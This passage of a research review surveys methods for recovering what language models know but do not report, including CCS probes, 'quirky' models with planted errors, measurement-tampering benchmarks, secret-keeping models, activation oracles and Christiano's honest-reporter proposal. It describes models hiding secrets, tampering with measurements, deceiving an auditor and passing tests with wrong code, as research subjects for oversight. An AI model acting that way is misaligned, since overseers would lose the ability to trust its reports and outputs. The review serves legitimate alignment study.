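| Wen and colleagues, chatbot preferences | Small model's labels | Training on correct labels | 77% of the gap with human-tuned methods, 3% with the agents' best | Mostly effort, but the search used correct answers |
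| Khan and colleagues, model judges | Verdict after a debate | Judge who reads the story | 17 points | Missing knowledge |
| Carro and colleagues, human judges | Verdict after a debate | Correct answers | 42 points | Missing knowledge |
| Kenton and colleagues, debate training | Weak judge's verdict after a critique | Training on correct final answers | 2.6 points | Unclear; probably the judge's limits, with extra computation on top |
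| Farquhar and colleagues, loans | Approval of each step | Decisions that use nationality | Up to about 30 points | None of these; the designers had ruled the information out |

Averaging the last few losses would not give a reliable general estimate, because they are measured against different ceilings. A ceiling of correct answers is stricter than one set by a judge who can read the story. All the ceilings also depend on answers that people have. When nobody can check a question, there are no correct labels to train a ceiling model on, and a system might know much more than such labels would bring out.

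One reason Burns and colleagues give for thinking their results are too optimistic is that their student models had probably read human discussions of similar questions, which made the knowledge fairly easy to draw out. Knowledge that a future system worked out for itself might be harder to reach. However, a model trained on unlabelled pictures could also do much better than the older image classifier that taught it, so having seen people's answers is not the whole explanation. That experiment still tested knowledge that people can check, since they can see what is in a picture.

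Their other reason is that the students had learned from human writing rather than the outputs of small models, so they had little practice at predicting their teachers. A system supervised by people would have had far more practice at predicting its evaluators, so the reassuring finding that larger students copied fewer errors might not hold.

The gap between supervisor and system may also grow larger than any in the table. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues that compared four kinds of oversight, including debate, and found that all four succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger. Better methods could offset this, and the agents' results suggest there is still a lot of room for improvement.

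But developers would have to choose among those methods without being able to check the results. The agents' second-best method recovered three quarters of the gap on maths but made performance worse on code. The researchers knew this only because they had the correct answers for both tasks.

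## How well do current methods recover what a system knows?

Indirect supervision leaves some of a system's knowledge unused. Developers might recover some of it by reading the system's hidden states, or by training the system to report more of what it knows. To test either method, researchers need a model that knows more than it reports, so that they can compare the method with simply asking the model.

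### Searching for truth without labels

A probe usually learns from statements labelled true or false, but people cannot label statements they cannot check. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore tried to train a probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be right answers to a clear question.

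They gave a language model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the hidden state each time. From each "Yes" version they subtracted the average of all the "Yes" versions, and they did the same for "No", so that the probe could not simply detect the last word. The probe then turned the two hidden states into probabilities, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, that each version was true. Training minimised the average of

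(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + (min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalises a probe that gives both versions a probability of 0.5.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on ten datasets, covering subjects such as film reviews, news topics and common sense. For each dataset, it trained the probe on 60 per cent of the questions and tested it on the rest. Across five models, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average. Taking the answer to which the model assigned the higher probability was right 62.8 per cent of the time, or 67.2 per cent after an adjustment that made the model choose each answer equally often. A probe trained on correct labels was right 83.7 per cent of the time. CCS recovered about a quarter of the gap between the adjusted answers and the labelled probe.

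A further test used prompts that began with incorrectly answered questions to mislead the models. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's adjusted answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. CCS stayed accurate on that model (82.1 per cent without the misleading questions and 83.8 per cent with them), which suggests that the prompt changed the model's answers more than its internal representations.

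The formula does not distinguish truth from falsehood, because a probe that reverses every answer scores equally well. Burns and colleagues used whichever of the two readings gave the higher accuracy on the test questions. They suggested a way to choose between them without labels, but the reported scores depend on knowing some answers.

### Many things are consistent besides knowledge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, found a more serious weakness in the formula. Take any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing the letter "q". Let *h* be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the others, and suppose a probe outputs *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. Both terms of the formula are then zero, so the probe gets a perfect score even if the property has nothing to do with the truth. The proof shows only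 that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to compute *h*, or training may not find a probe that does.

To see what training finds in practice, the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS probes did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Depending on their random starting values, many of them instead identified the added word perfectly. Two simpler methods that also use no labels behaved similarly.

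Nobody would add such words to real data, so another experiment added a person's opinion instead. The prompts described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, which was randomly chosen to be positive or negative. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, and almost half of the CCS probes learned to predict her answers on the subject where she was wrong.

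A consistency test does not distinguish an honest reporter from an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator's opinions pass it as easily as the system's own knowledge does. An evaluator who thinks the diamond is safe also thinks it is false that the diamond is gone. Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods without labels to have the same difficulty separating a model's knowledge from that of someone it simulates. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the difficulty to CCS's assumption that, once researchers have removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the most prominent remaining difference is knowledge. It may be something else.

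### Alice is right and Bob is wrong

Developers do have trustworthy labels for easy questions, so a probe could learn from those and then answer harder ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, using models they had trained to give wrong answers when the prompt contained a particular name. They trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes/no questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice, and to follow a rule that produces plausible mistakes when it contained Bob. On addition problems, for instance, the Bob rule accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. When the question is whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the rule relies on the presence of words such as "not" and "never".

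The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt and her correct answers as labels. They then tested the probes on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. They scored each probe by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. The best probe scored 0.79. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, about the same as the model's own output, and a probe trained on correct answers with Alice in the prompt scored 0.87. The best method therefore recovered 75 per cent of the gap between Bob's answers and what the model knew.

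That result is much better evidence for probing than CCS provided. Alice's labels fit two rules, "give the right answer" and "give the answer the model is about to give", and the rules diverge only when Bob appears. Probes on middle layers usually followed the first rule, and probes on late layers sometimes followed the second. Mallen and colleagues could choose the layer without using any of Bob's questions, by taking the earliest layer where the probe does nearly as well on the type of question it was trained on as it does on any layer.

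The way the prompts were written does not seem to be the only reason the correct answer survived. In the addition prompts, the name comes after the sum, so the model has already read the sum when it learns who is answering, and Bob's rule also requires the true sum. In the questions about implication, the name comes first and Bob's rule can ignore the truth, yet the best probe still recovered 86 per cent of the gap, compared with 81 per cent for addition. Another possible explanation is that the same model also has to answer correctly for Alice, so training preserves its ability to find the right answer. A system trained only to please its evaluators might lose that ability.

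The best probe recovered 92 per cent of the gap on review sentiment but only 40 per cent on science questions. Planting the errors by adjusting all of a model's parameters, rather than by training a small add-on, reduced average recovery from 76 to 69 per cent in a comparison that left out the largest model. CCS does not use labels, but this gave it no advantage. It recovered 54 per cent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions and 15 per cent when trained on everything. On one model, varying the wording of the prompts reduced CCS's recovery from 67 per cent to about zero, while recovery by the best probe trained with labels fell only from 87 to 83 per cent.

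Developers could try to detect when a model's answer is unreliable instead of recovering the correct one. Mallen and colleagues recorded how probes at every layer responded to Alice's easy questions and measured how far new cases departed from that pattern. The resulting detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of up to 0.95. But Bob's name alone makes a prompt unusual, so the detector may have been responding partly to the name rather than to wrong answers. On three datasets where the model behaved much the same for both names, the detector built on the best probe still scored 0.75 to 0.90. It was nearly perfect on most of the others, which suggests that it responded both to the name and to the model's different behaviour.

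### Faking the measurements

The SmartVault's owners have a harder problem than the people questioning Bob, because someone may have interfered with the camera that their labels depend on. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the vault into a set of short computer programs. Each program creates a vault with a diamond in it, and then a protector and a robber change things. The program then measures how shiny the vault's contents are, how hard they are, and whether a printed description mentions a diamond. The protector may overwrite the shininess and description measurements so that they always look right, and the robber may then replace the diamond with an equally hard rock.

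Models learned to predict the measurements from the program. In 5,000 trusted examples, built from simple actions, the measurements were always correct. In 20,000 untrusted examples, the measurements could be misleading, and the researchers withheld whether the diamond was there. The test was to take programs in which all three measurements were positive and distinguish those where the diamond was there from those where it was gone. A model that only predicts the measurements would classify the diamond as present in both cases.

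The most successful approach on several datasets used disagreement between measurements. If the hardness test finds a diamond but the printed description does not, something has probably gone wrong. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish untrusted cases where the measurements disagreed from trusted cases, where they always agreed. They then applied it to untrusted cases where every measurement was positive. They hoped that partial and complete tampering would leave similar traces in the model's hidden states, even though complete tampering leaves no trace in the measurements.

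Four methods, including this one, beat simple training on the measurements, but Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how well the methods did. They say in their discussion of the vault results that all the methods fall well short of a model trained on the truth, but in their summary of the datasets they say four come close to it.

The vault test also left out programs in which someone had tampered but the diamond was still there. This is reasonable if the purpose is to stop rewarding tampering, because a tampering detector and a diamond detector would both do that. But a high score does not show that a probe has recovered whether the diamond is in the vault, because the probe could be detecting only the tampering.

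Results were worse on more realistic data. One dataset contained stories about an AI system that has to earn a certain profit and sometimes deceives the auditor who checks its bank account. Looking for signs of disagreement worked best there too, but was still far from perfect, and some probes trained only on the trusted stories did worse than chance. On another dataset, the task was to find incorrect programs that pass all the tests supplied with them. For example, a function meant to add two numbers might double the first instead, which passes if the only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. None of the special methods closed much of the gap to a model trained on the truth, and simple training did better than most of them. The models were also poor at predicting the test results, so in many cases they may have had no relevant knowledge to recover.

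### Models that keep secrets

A probe has to be trained for a single question, and it outputs a number as the answer. An alternative is to train a second language model to read the first model's hidden states and answer questions about them in words. Researchers tested this on models with secrets, which Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*.

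Researchers trained three types of language model to keep a secret. One gives hints about a secret word without saying it. Another follows a coded instruction in its prompt without revealing what the instruction was. The third gives advice suited to a user of one gender while denying that it knows the user's gender. To confirm that each model had learned its secret, the researchers gave it tasks that required the secret. A smaller language model then acted as an auditor, trying to guess the secret from the model's replies with the help of various tools.

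For these models, tools that examined hidden states generally helped the auditor, but the best methods used only text. These methods had the model continue a text in ways that its secrecy training had not fully covered, and they recovered the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90 per cent of the time. Every method had more trouble with the secret word.

Cywiński and colleagues offer an explanation that applies to other methods too. A model can refuse to discuss its secret without retrieving it, and its hidden states during the refusal then contain no trace of the secret. The model may still hold the information in its parameters, but someone has to get the model to use it before a probe or a second model can read it.

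Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to do this reading. An Activation Oracle is a copy of a language model whose prompt contains placeholders for another model's hidden states. If *h* is the oracle's own hidden state at a placeholder and *v* is the vector from the other model, the oracle continues from

*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. This scales the inserted vector to the size that the oracle is used to. The rest of the prompt is an ordinary question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?"

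The training set had about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions the original model had received. Others involved classifying texts, for example by whether a statement was true, or predicting the words just before or after the text that produced the hidden states. None of the examples came from a model with a planted secret.

The oracle nevertheless identified the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. For the coded instruction, it scored 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent. It also matched or beat the best text-only method on two of the three types of secret. The researchers collected the hidden states while the model gave replies that did not reveal the secret, so the oracle must have obtained at least some of its answers from those states and not from the text.

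Another test used models trained on invented facts about 100 fictional people. The oracle was given only the hidden states from "My name is Maria Silva" and had to name her favourite food or sport. It was right about 14 per cent of the time for open models, against about 5 per cent without the special training, and 35 per cent of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models answered correctly more than 80 per cent of the time when asked an open-ended question, but they fell to near chance on yes/no versions, so they may not have held the facts very securely. A model probably does not retrieve everything it could recall about a person when it reads their name, so a tool limited to those hidden states is at a disadvantage.

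Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle often guesses wrongly and gives no sign of doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence, using four oracles and the secret-word task. The most accurate was to list the possible answers in advance and have the oracle score each one. An auditor can do this for a secret that is known to be a common word, but would struggle to list the possible reasons an AI system thinks a bridge will fail.

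### Explanations that are informative but wrong

An oracle trained on known answers can get the same reward by reading the other model's conclusion from its hidden states or by working out what a person would conclude, just as the SmartVault's reporter can. The success with planted secrets is some evidence that oracles read the hidden states, but it does not show what they would do when the conclusion in those states differs from what a person would expect.

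A newer design does not need labelled answers. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed and tested on three Claude models. One language model turns a hidden state into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the hidden state from the description alone. Training improves the reconstruction, so it does not reward predicting how a human evaluator would judge the description. The descriptions are readable and informative, but they include demonstrably false claims about the text that the model under study was reading, and further training does not make these claims less frequent.

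This may be because a description can be useful for reconstruction without being true. The two models could come to use "a sad letter from a soldier" for a pattern of numbers that has nothing to do with soldiers, and the reconstruction would still work. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev that fits this explanation. Descriptions trained for reconstruction could be matched to the right hidden state among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying what the hidden states were about.

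Other recent work tries to reduce such errors. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) notes that explanations can omit information or add plausible details that the hidden state does not support, partly because the explainer is a language model with its own priors. It proposes a two-stage training method meant to reduce both problems. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains one explainer for several models, and its performance generally improves as the number of training questions grows from 200,000 to about 950,000. More data should help with subjects that people can write questions about.

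An explainer may also miss information that is clearly present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles with blind spots for particular concepts and distinguishes what a hidden state represents from what an oracle can put into words. So even if an oracle reports no sign of tampering, the model may still represent it.

A model's written reasoning can also show knowledge that its final answer omits, but that reasoning can be incomplete. Chen and colleagues found that models used leaked test cases without disclosing this in their reasoning.

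### Training a model to answer for an ideal evaluator

Unlike these tools, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* changes how the model is trained. It adds a description of the evaluator to each training example, then describes an ideal evaluator when the model is in use. This would favour an honest reporter if the model learned that better evaluators' verdicts get closer to the truth, but not if it only extrapolated to the verdicts of an extremely careful person.

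The researchers tried the method in two small experiments. In the first, they trained a model on political writing from four perspectives, two progressive and two conservative, with each example labelled by perspective. They then asked the model for writing with a label it had not seen in training, one for unbiased writing. Another language model judged whether the trained model treated opposing requests equally.

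In the second experiment, a user proposed an answer to a single-digit addition problem and the model had to say whether the answer was correct. The label gave the evaluator's "suggestibility" as a percentage. Training used labels from 33 to 100 per cent, and the test used 0 per cent. Both experiments included a model trained with shuffled labels, to check that any benefit came from the labels' content.

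| | Even-handed responses | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 82.0% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 49.8% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% | 73.8% |

Correct labels clearly helped, undoing about half the damage from one-sided examples in the political experiment. But the original model, before any of this training, was more even-handed when given the same request to be unbiased, though it refused more requests. An unbiased perspective also lies between the progressive and conservative ones, so the model did not have to go beyond the range of its evaluators to reach it.

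The addition experiment does not necessarily require such a step, even though a suggestibility of 0 per cent was outside the training range. When the user's answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing, where *s* is the evaluator's suggestibility on a scale from 0 to 1.5. Training used values of *s* from 0.5 to 1.5 in equal proportions, so in half of the training cases *s* was below 1 and the truthful response already received the higher reward. A model that understood the label could learn to be truthful for less suggestible evaluators and to agree with more suggestible ones, which would make it truthful at 0 per cent as well.

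Without labels, *s* averages 1, and when the user is wrong, telling the truth and agreeing get the same reward. Agreeing is always rewarded when the user is right, so the best simple policy is to always agree. That policy would be correct about half the time, and the model trained without labels scored close to that level.

Results also varied widely between runs. Six of nine runs with correct labels produced a model that used them. The researchers chose which version of the model to keep partly by testing it at a suggestibility outside the training range, which developers could not do without an evaluator that good.

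These results show that a model can learn to adapt to a description of its evaluator, but not that it becomes an honest reporter. Neither experiment includes factual questions that even the best evaluator in training would get wrong, and only on such questions would a truthful answer for the ideal evaluator differ from a good imitation of the training evaluators.

### Planted knowledge, known answers and human concepts

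Apart from CCS, most of these methods have been tested on recovering something that researchers deliberately put in the model. This makes scoring possible, but it can also make the task too easy. In an early version of their experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models without mixing in much unrelated conversation. The models' hidden states were then biased towards the secret on almost any subject, and tools that examined the models' internals did unrealistically well. The researchers corrected this but still suspect that secrets acquired through longer and more varied training would be more spread out and harder to find.

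Planting knowledge could also make it harder to recover. Cywiński and colleagues trained their models to resist questions about the secret, whereas an ordinary model may leave something out just because its training never rewarded mentioning it. The results therefore don't establish whether natural latent knowledge would be easier or harder to recover overall. They show that success in one context may not carry over to another, even when the same researchers planted the knowledge in both.

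Knowing the correct answers helps researchers choose a method as well as score it. Burns and colleagues needed them to decide which end of the probe meant "true". Karvonen and colleagues wrote two prompts for each type of secret and kept whichever did better on validation examples. Roger and colleagues used the truth about their untrusted examples to choose which methods to feature. Each of these choices may be minor, but all of them would be harder if nobody could check the results. Mallen and colleagues' rule for choosing a layer is valuable because it can be applied without correct answers, although they still needed those answers to find out that the rule worked.

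The concepts were also ones people already had. A person could label a sum as true, recognise a stolen diamond in a program, or name a favourite food. A probe trained on such labels can detect only the concepts they cover, and an explainer has to describe what it finds in words.

The results with Bob are still a real advance for familiar concepts. After training on easy questions, the best probe often got hard ones right even when the model's own answer was wrong, so training on a system's hidden states may make more of its knowledge accessible than training on its outputs alone. But developers who used such a probe on questions they could not check would have to judge whether they were getting the 92 per cent recovery seen on the sentiment questions or the 40 per cent seen on the science questions.

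## Would recovering hidden knowledge remove the cost of aligned proxies?

Christiano and colleagues thought that getting a capable system to answer ordinary questions honestly might be enough for people to use it safely and still keep up with unaligned rivals. The reviewer who described the penalty for indirection was less hopeful and expected any way of recovering a system's hidden knowledge to bring a new cost or danger.

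### What a solution must not cost

Christiano and colleagues start from a model that developers could train without any regard for safety, which they call the unaligned benchmark. A solution modifies this model so that, after producing its usual output, it can also answer a question in ordinary language. Training has to take a similar amount of computation, and the trained model has to meet three conditions:

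- It runs in about the same time as the benchmark.
- When nobody asks it a question, its loss is close to the benchmark's.
- When somebody does ask, it never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another.

The first two conditions exclude methods that make a system honest by making it less capable. A SmartVault whose predictor could only forecast events that people can follow would have little hidden knowledge, but it would not count as a solution because it would predict the video less accurately than the benchmark.

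These conditions do not ensure that people benefit from everything the system predicts. The predictor's loss would stay low even if the vault's owners asked the wrong questions or turned down good plans, so whether honest answers remove the cost of a proxy depends on how people use them to choose plans.

### Asking why things look normal

Narrow elicitation does not cover the question "How good are the consequences of this plan?" Answering it might require deciding whether some alien form of life matters morally, which could take concepts nobody has yet. Christiano and colleagues propose that people instead ask why a predicted future looks the way it does.

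If the predicted video shows people living normal lives, the ordinary explanation is that they are safe and the camera works. But the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, or the people might be machines built to look human, actors trained to seem happy, or humans with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. In each case, the scene looks normal only because somebody worked to make it look that way. A moving picture, for example, could have shown almost anything. People only have to learn that the ordinary explanation is false.

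This requires people to already have an explanation. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a number between 1 and 10, and he says "seven" because tiny machines in his brain affected one of his neurons. People have no explanation for such a choice beyond chance, so the three authors would accept "chance" as an answer. If Alice instead asks for the capital of France, people would explain Bob's answer by saying that he knows the capital and is inclined to tell the truth. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain responsible for this and makes him say "Paris", it is plainly wrong to report that he answered from what he learned in school.

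### Delegating one day at a time

Christiano and colleagues propose turning such answers into a goal through a form of indirect normativity that asks people only for short-range judgements. A person judges which version of themselves, one day from now, they would most trust to take over the decision, so they do not have to judge the distant future themselves.

1. The system considers many plans and predicts the world that each would produce. Most of these worlds contain a version of the man one day later.
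2. He compares these versions by asking the system what happened to them. In one world the system locked his door and he ate dinner, while in another it left the door open and he missed a meal. He chooses the version he would rather delegate to. (He can also choose somebody else, for instance if he is about to die.)
3. That delegate chooses among the versions that exist a day later still. The system has to predict this choice, because the delegate does not exist yet.
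4. After many rounds, the system predicts how much the last delegate would like each plan now available, and carries out the plan that this delegate likes best.

The authors expect a system to understand that distant delegates would be unhappy to find themselves powerless, but not to know in detail what those delegates will want. It should therefore keep people safe, gain flexible influence on their behalf, and use that influence once they have worked out what they want.

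An unaligned system with long-term goals has to plan in much the same way, since it gathers resources for later copies of itself, which will use them to gather more. If the distant future is too uncertain for any system to influence, an aligned system loses nothing by ignoring it. The authors therefore expect good results if the aligned system is as capable as its rivals, reasons competently about people, and answers questions honestly.

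The scheme also assumes that keeping people safe and fairly happy would not much hinder the pursuit of influence, and that people are content for AI systems to wait while they decide what they want. A rival willing to release a plague would make the first assumption less likely to hold.

Small mistakes could also accumulate. Suppose each daily handover has a 99.99 per cent chance of preserving what the man would really endorse, and any mistake is permanent. The chance that nothing has gone wrong after ten years is then 0.9999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 69 per cent. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already live this way, because everyone's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. This reasonably answers the worry that the scheme adds a new danger, but it gives little reason to expect a good outcome, and they say it is not at all clear that the process leads somewhere good.

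### How much of the loss would disappear

The engineers declared the bridge safe because they never discussed the pattern in the vibration records. Whether the bridge will be standing in a year is a narrow question, so an honest reporter would tell them that it won't be. They would not need to understand the pattern. They also would not need a record of 50 correct warnings, because they would trust the method used to train the reporter.

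Honest reporting would remove much of the loss that occurs when knowledge never enters a deliberation or when nobody can justify a good plan. It would also save computation, because the reporter translates a conclusion the system has already reached, whereas a committee has to reach it again. Christiano and colleagues suggest that debaters could also support their predictions by questioning an honest reporter, instead of breaking every factual claim into steps that a person can judge.

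The example of 100 plans gives an idea of the size of the gain. Each plan is worth *X* + *Z*, and people can assess only *X*. Suppose an honest reporter gives them an estimate of *Z* that captures a share *q* of its variance. They choose the plan with the highest total of *X* and this estimate, so the chosen plan is worth

2.51 × √(1 + *q*)

on average, and the loss is 1 − √((1 + *q*)/2).

| Share of *Z*'s variance recovered | Average value of the chosen plan | Loss |
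|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.51 | 29% |
| 25% | 2.80 | 21% |
| 50% | 3.07 | 13% |
| 75% | 3.32 | 6% |
| 100% | 3.55 | 0% |

An evaluation simulator recovers none of *Z*. If its answers only repeat what people already believe about each plan, those people keep choosing by *X* and get 2.51.

They could also do worse than that if the simulator's answers depend on superficial features of the plans that people find convincing but that are unrelated to *Z*. If people mistake these answers for an honest report of half the variance, they expect the chosen plan to be worth 3.07, but on average it is worth only 2.05. Trusting the wrong reporter has introduced a Goodhart failure that was absent from the original example. People who cannot tell the two kinds of reporter apart must therefore weigh a possible gain of 0.56 against a possible loss of 0.46.

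### Does safety always have a price?

The reviewer thought that safety and performance probably trade off inherently, so that any method of unlocking inaccessible information would either "expose another attack vector or introduce another performance penalty". The reviewer does not argue for this at length, but several proposals show such a tradeoff. Rating a system's answers wastes less of its ability than having it imitate people, but it rewards answers that only look good. MONA prevents some forms of cheating but would probably also prevent moves like AlphaGo's move 37.

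An honest reporter can still make mistakes. If a system searches for plans that get reassuring answers from the reporter, it may find ones the reporter is wrong about, just as it can exploit a human evaluator's mistakes.

These examples do not show that a trade-off is unavoidable. A method that met the conditions of Christiano and colleagues in every case would come close to refuting the claim, and nobody has proved that such a method cannot exist. The size of the penalty matters more than whether there is one. Suppose a reporter recovers half of *Z*'s variance but needs so much computation that the system can consider only 50 plans instead of 100. The chosen plan is then worth 2.75, compared with 2.51 without the reporter. The reporter would stop being worthwhile only if the search shrank to about 30 plans.

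An unaligned rival that gets 3.55 would still be ahead. The reviewer hoped for a period in which aligned superhuman systems are in use and nobody has deployed an unaligned system powerful enough to transform the world. People would use this time to set up defences. Even a large loss would then be acceptable, because the aligned systems would have no strong competitor.

According to Christiano and colleagues, some people who are optimistic about alignment have a similar hope. They expect methods such as debate to be good enough for weaker systems, which would then help people reach a more stable position before hidden knowledge becomes a serious problem. This avoids having to solve the worst case, but someone must keep dangerous rivals from appearing in the meantime. The defences must also hold later against systems that may know more than the ones that designed them.

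### Manipulation that nobody would notice

Narrow questions can reveal that the ordinary explanation of an event is false. But when people have no explanation, they cannot use the answers to distinguish chance from a clever plan that works for reasons they do not understand. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer chose in order to increase the number of paperclips. Five years after seeing it, a man decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes himself to making them. Nothing in those five years looks wrong to him. A system that relied on his later opinion would rate showing him the advertisement as an excellent decision.

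The authors would rely on this manipulation being rare instead of asking the system to detect it. It is rare because it happens only if someone selects the advertisement very carefully. Beforehand, the man has no strong preference among the many harmless-looking advertisements he could see, so the system can consider what he would conclude after each of them. If there are 1,000 and only one turns him into a paperclip enthusiast, 999 of his possible later selves will think that covering the world in paperclips is a bad outcome. He can reject that outcome without learning how the advertisement worked.

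Averaging over possible futures can also reject something good. Suppose people reason well only in air of a certain composition, and in any other air they slowly go mad without obvious early symptoms. A system that averaged over many kinds of air would find that most of a person's future selves were mad, and their conclusions would outweigh those of the sane ones. The proposed remedies are for the system to favour conditions like those to which people are adapted, isolate people from some kinds of change, or agree with other AI systems to change things slowly. This caution could itself be a competitive disadvantage if rivals did not agree to slow down.

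A system might also find it easier to make its future judges happy with any outcome than to make money in a competitive economy. To remove this incentive, the authors propose having a person in one possible future evaluate a different one. Manipulating the people in a future would then not improve that future's score.

All of this requires the system to answer questions about things that will not happen. It may have reliable answers about its own options, because it predicts their consequences before choosing, but know much less about a rival's. For instance, it could be sure that a skilled marketer will find an effective advertisement without being able to describe any that the marketer considered. Christiano and colleagues find it fairly plausible that answering such questions will remain an open problem even if someone solves narrow elicitation.

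Christiano and colleagues accept that important events may happen that people can't ask about because they lack the concepts. This matters less for competition if the events affect something familiar. If a rival uses unknown physics to seize the electricity grid, the grid's owners can still ask whether they will control it next year.

Delayed effects are harder to ask about. A king in 1700 could have questioned an honest adviser at length about harvests and armies, and still sold land whose uranium would matter only centuries later. The delegation scheme addresses this problem, because delegates who knew about uranium would object to the sale and the system should take their objection into account. But the system can do this only if it can predict, at least roughly, what people will object to after they learn things that nobody understands now.

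### Recovering ability without any labels

Whether elicitation improves performance is partly an empirical question. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to bring out what a language model can do without giving it any correct answers. In their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), a pretrained model labels a set of claims as true or false, and the researchers then train it on its own labels. The search looks for a set of labels *D* with a high value of

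*U*(*D*) = α *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*).

Here *P*(*D*) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each label given the others. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both being labeled true, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose two of the claims are that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests. If the model relates both to the same idea, labelling one as true makes it easier to predict that the other is true. To avoid contradictions, the model must then label the reversed claims as false. Without the contradiction count, it could often get a high score by giving every claim the same label.

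There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the search starts with a few random labels (usually eight), adds or changes one at a time, and repairs contradictions as they arise. It keeps every change that raises *U*. It also keeps some changes that lower *U*, less often as the search goes on, which helps it avoid getting stuck.

The table gives the percentage of test cases that models got right after training.

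| Task | Reference labels | The model's own labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| Telling true answers from common misconceptions | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

The reference labels for the third task were ordinary human judgements, one for each example, and for the others they were the correct answers.

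The blog task is the most relevant here because people are bad at it. Five annotators were right only about 60 per cent of the time. A model trained on its own labels closed 96 per cent of the gap between the annotators' accuracy and that of a model trained on correct labels. In this case, people could get nearly all of the performance without having the knowledge themselves.

The researchers also had Claude 4 Sonnet's pretrained model label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train a chat assistant. On average this assistant did as well as one trained with human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in production. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. Another reward model scored the assistants, so the results may miss faults that it does not penalise.

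Wen and colleagues tested whether pretrained models' tolerance for mistakes in their labels could explain this result. They added random errors to correct labels until the labels were exactly as accurate as the model's own. The altered labels worked substantially worse. The researchers suspect that a model's own labels are easier to learn from because they fit its understanding of the task.

ICM fails when nothing prompts the model to use the right concept. It did no better than guessing in a test where the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as the better of two, but the model was told only to choose the better poem.

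*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for both the success and the failure. It shows that ICM, debate and some related methods all favour behaviour to which the model assigns high joint probability. They succeed when the model's prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns before any training on the task, closely approximates the process that produced the data. Although the search uses no labels, the paper calls the procedure as a whole semi-supervised, because earlier training supplied the prior. If that training had left the model with a consistent misconception, a search for coherence would probably preserve it.

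Coherence does not single out the truth any more than the consistency that CCS relies on. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to infer the values of different groups of people. On questions about opinions in different countries, a model given the inferred labels as examples was right 71.7 per cent of the time, compared with 71.2 per cent when given real labels. The method brought no significant gain for Nigeria and Russia, and results for Brazil got worse. Inferring values this way would be useful for the delegation scheme, which depends on predicting what people would say. The paper also shows that ICM can bring out what somebody thinks as readily as what is true.

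### When something else is more prominent than the truth

The tasks in these experiments may have been unusually favourable. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on data with the difficulties they expect in real use. Some used no labels, including CCS and a method similar to ICM that needs less compute and repeatedly relabels examples with the model's own predictions. Another was a probe trained on labels for the easy task of comparing the sizes of numbers.

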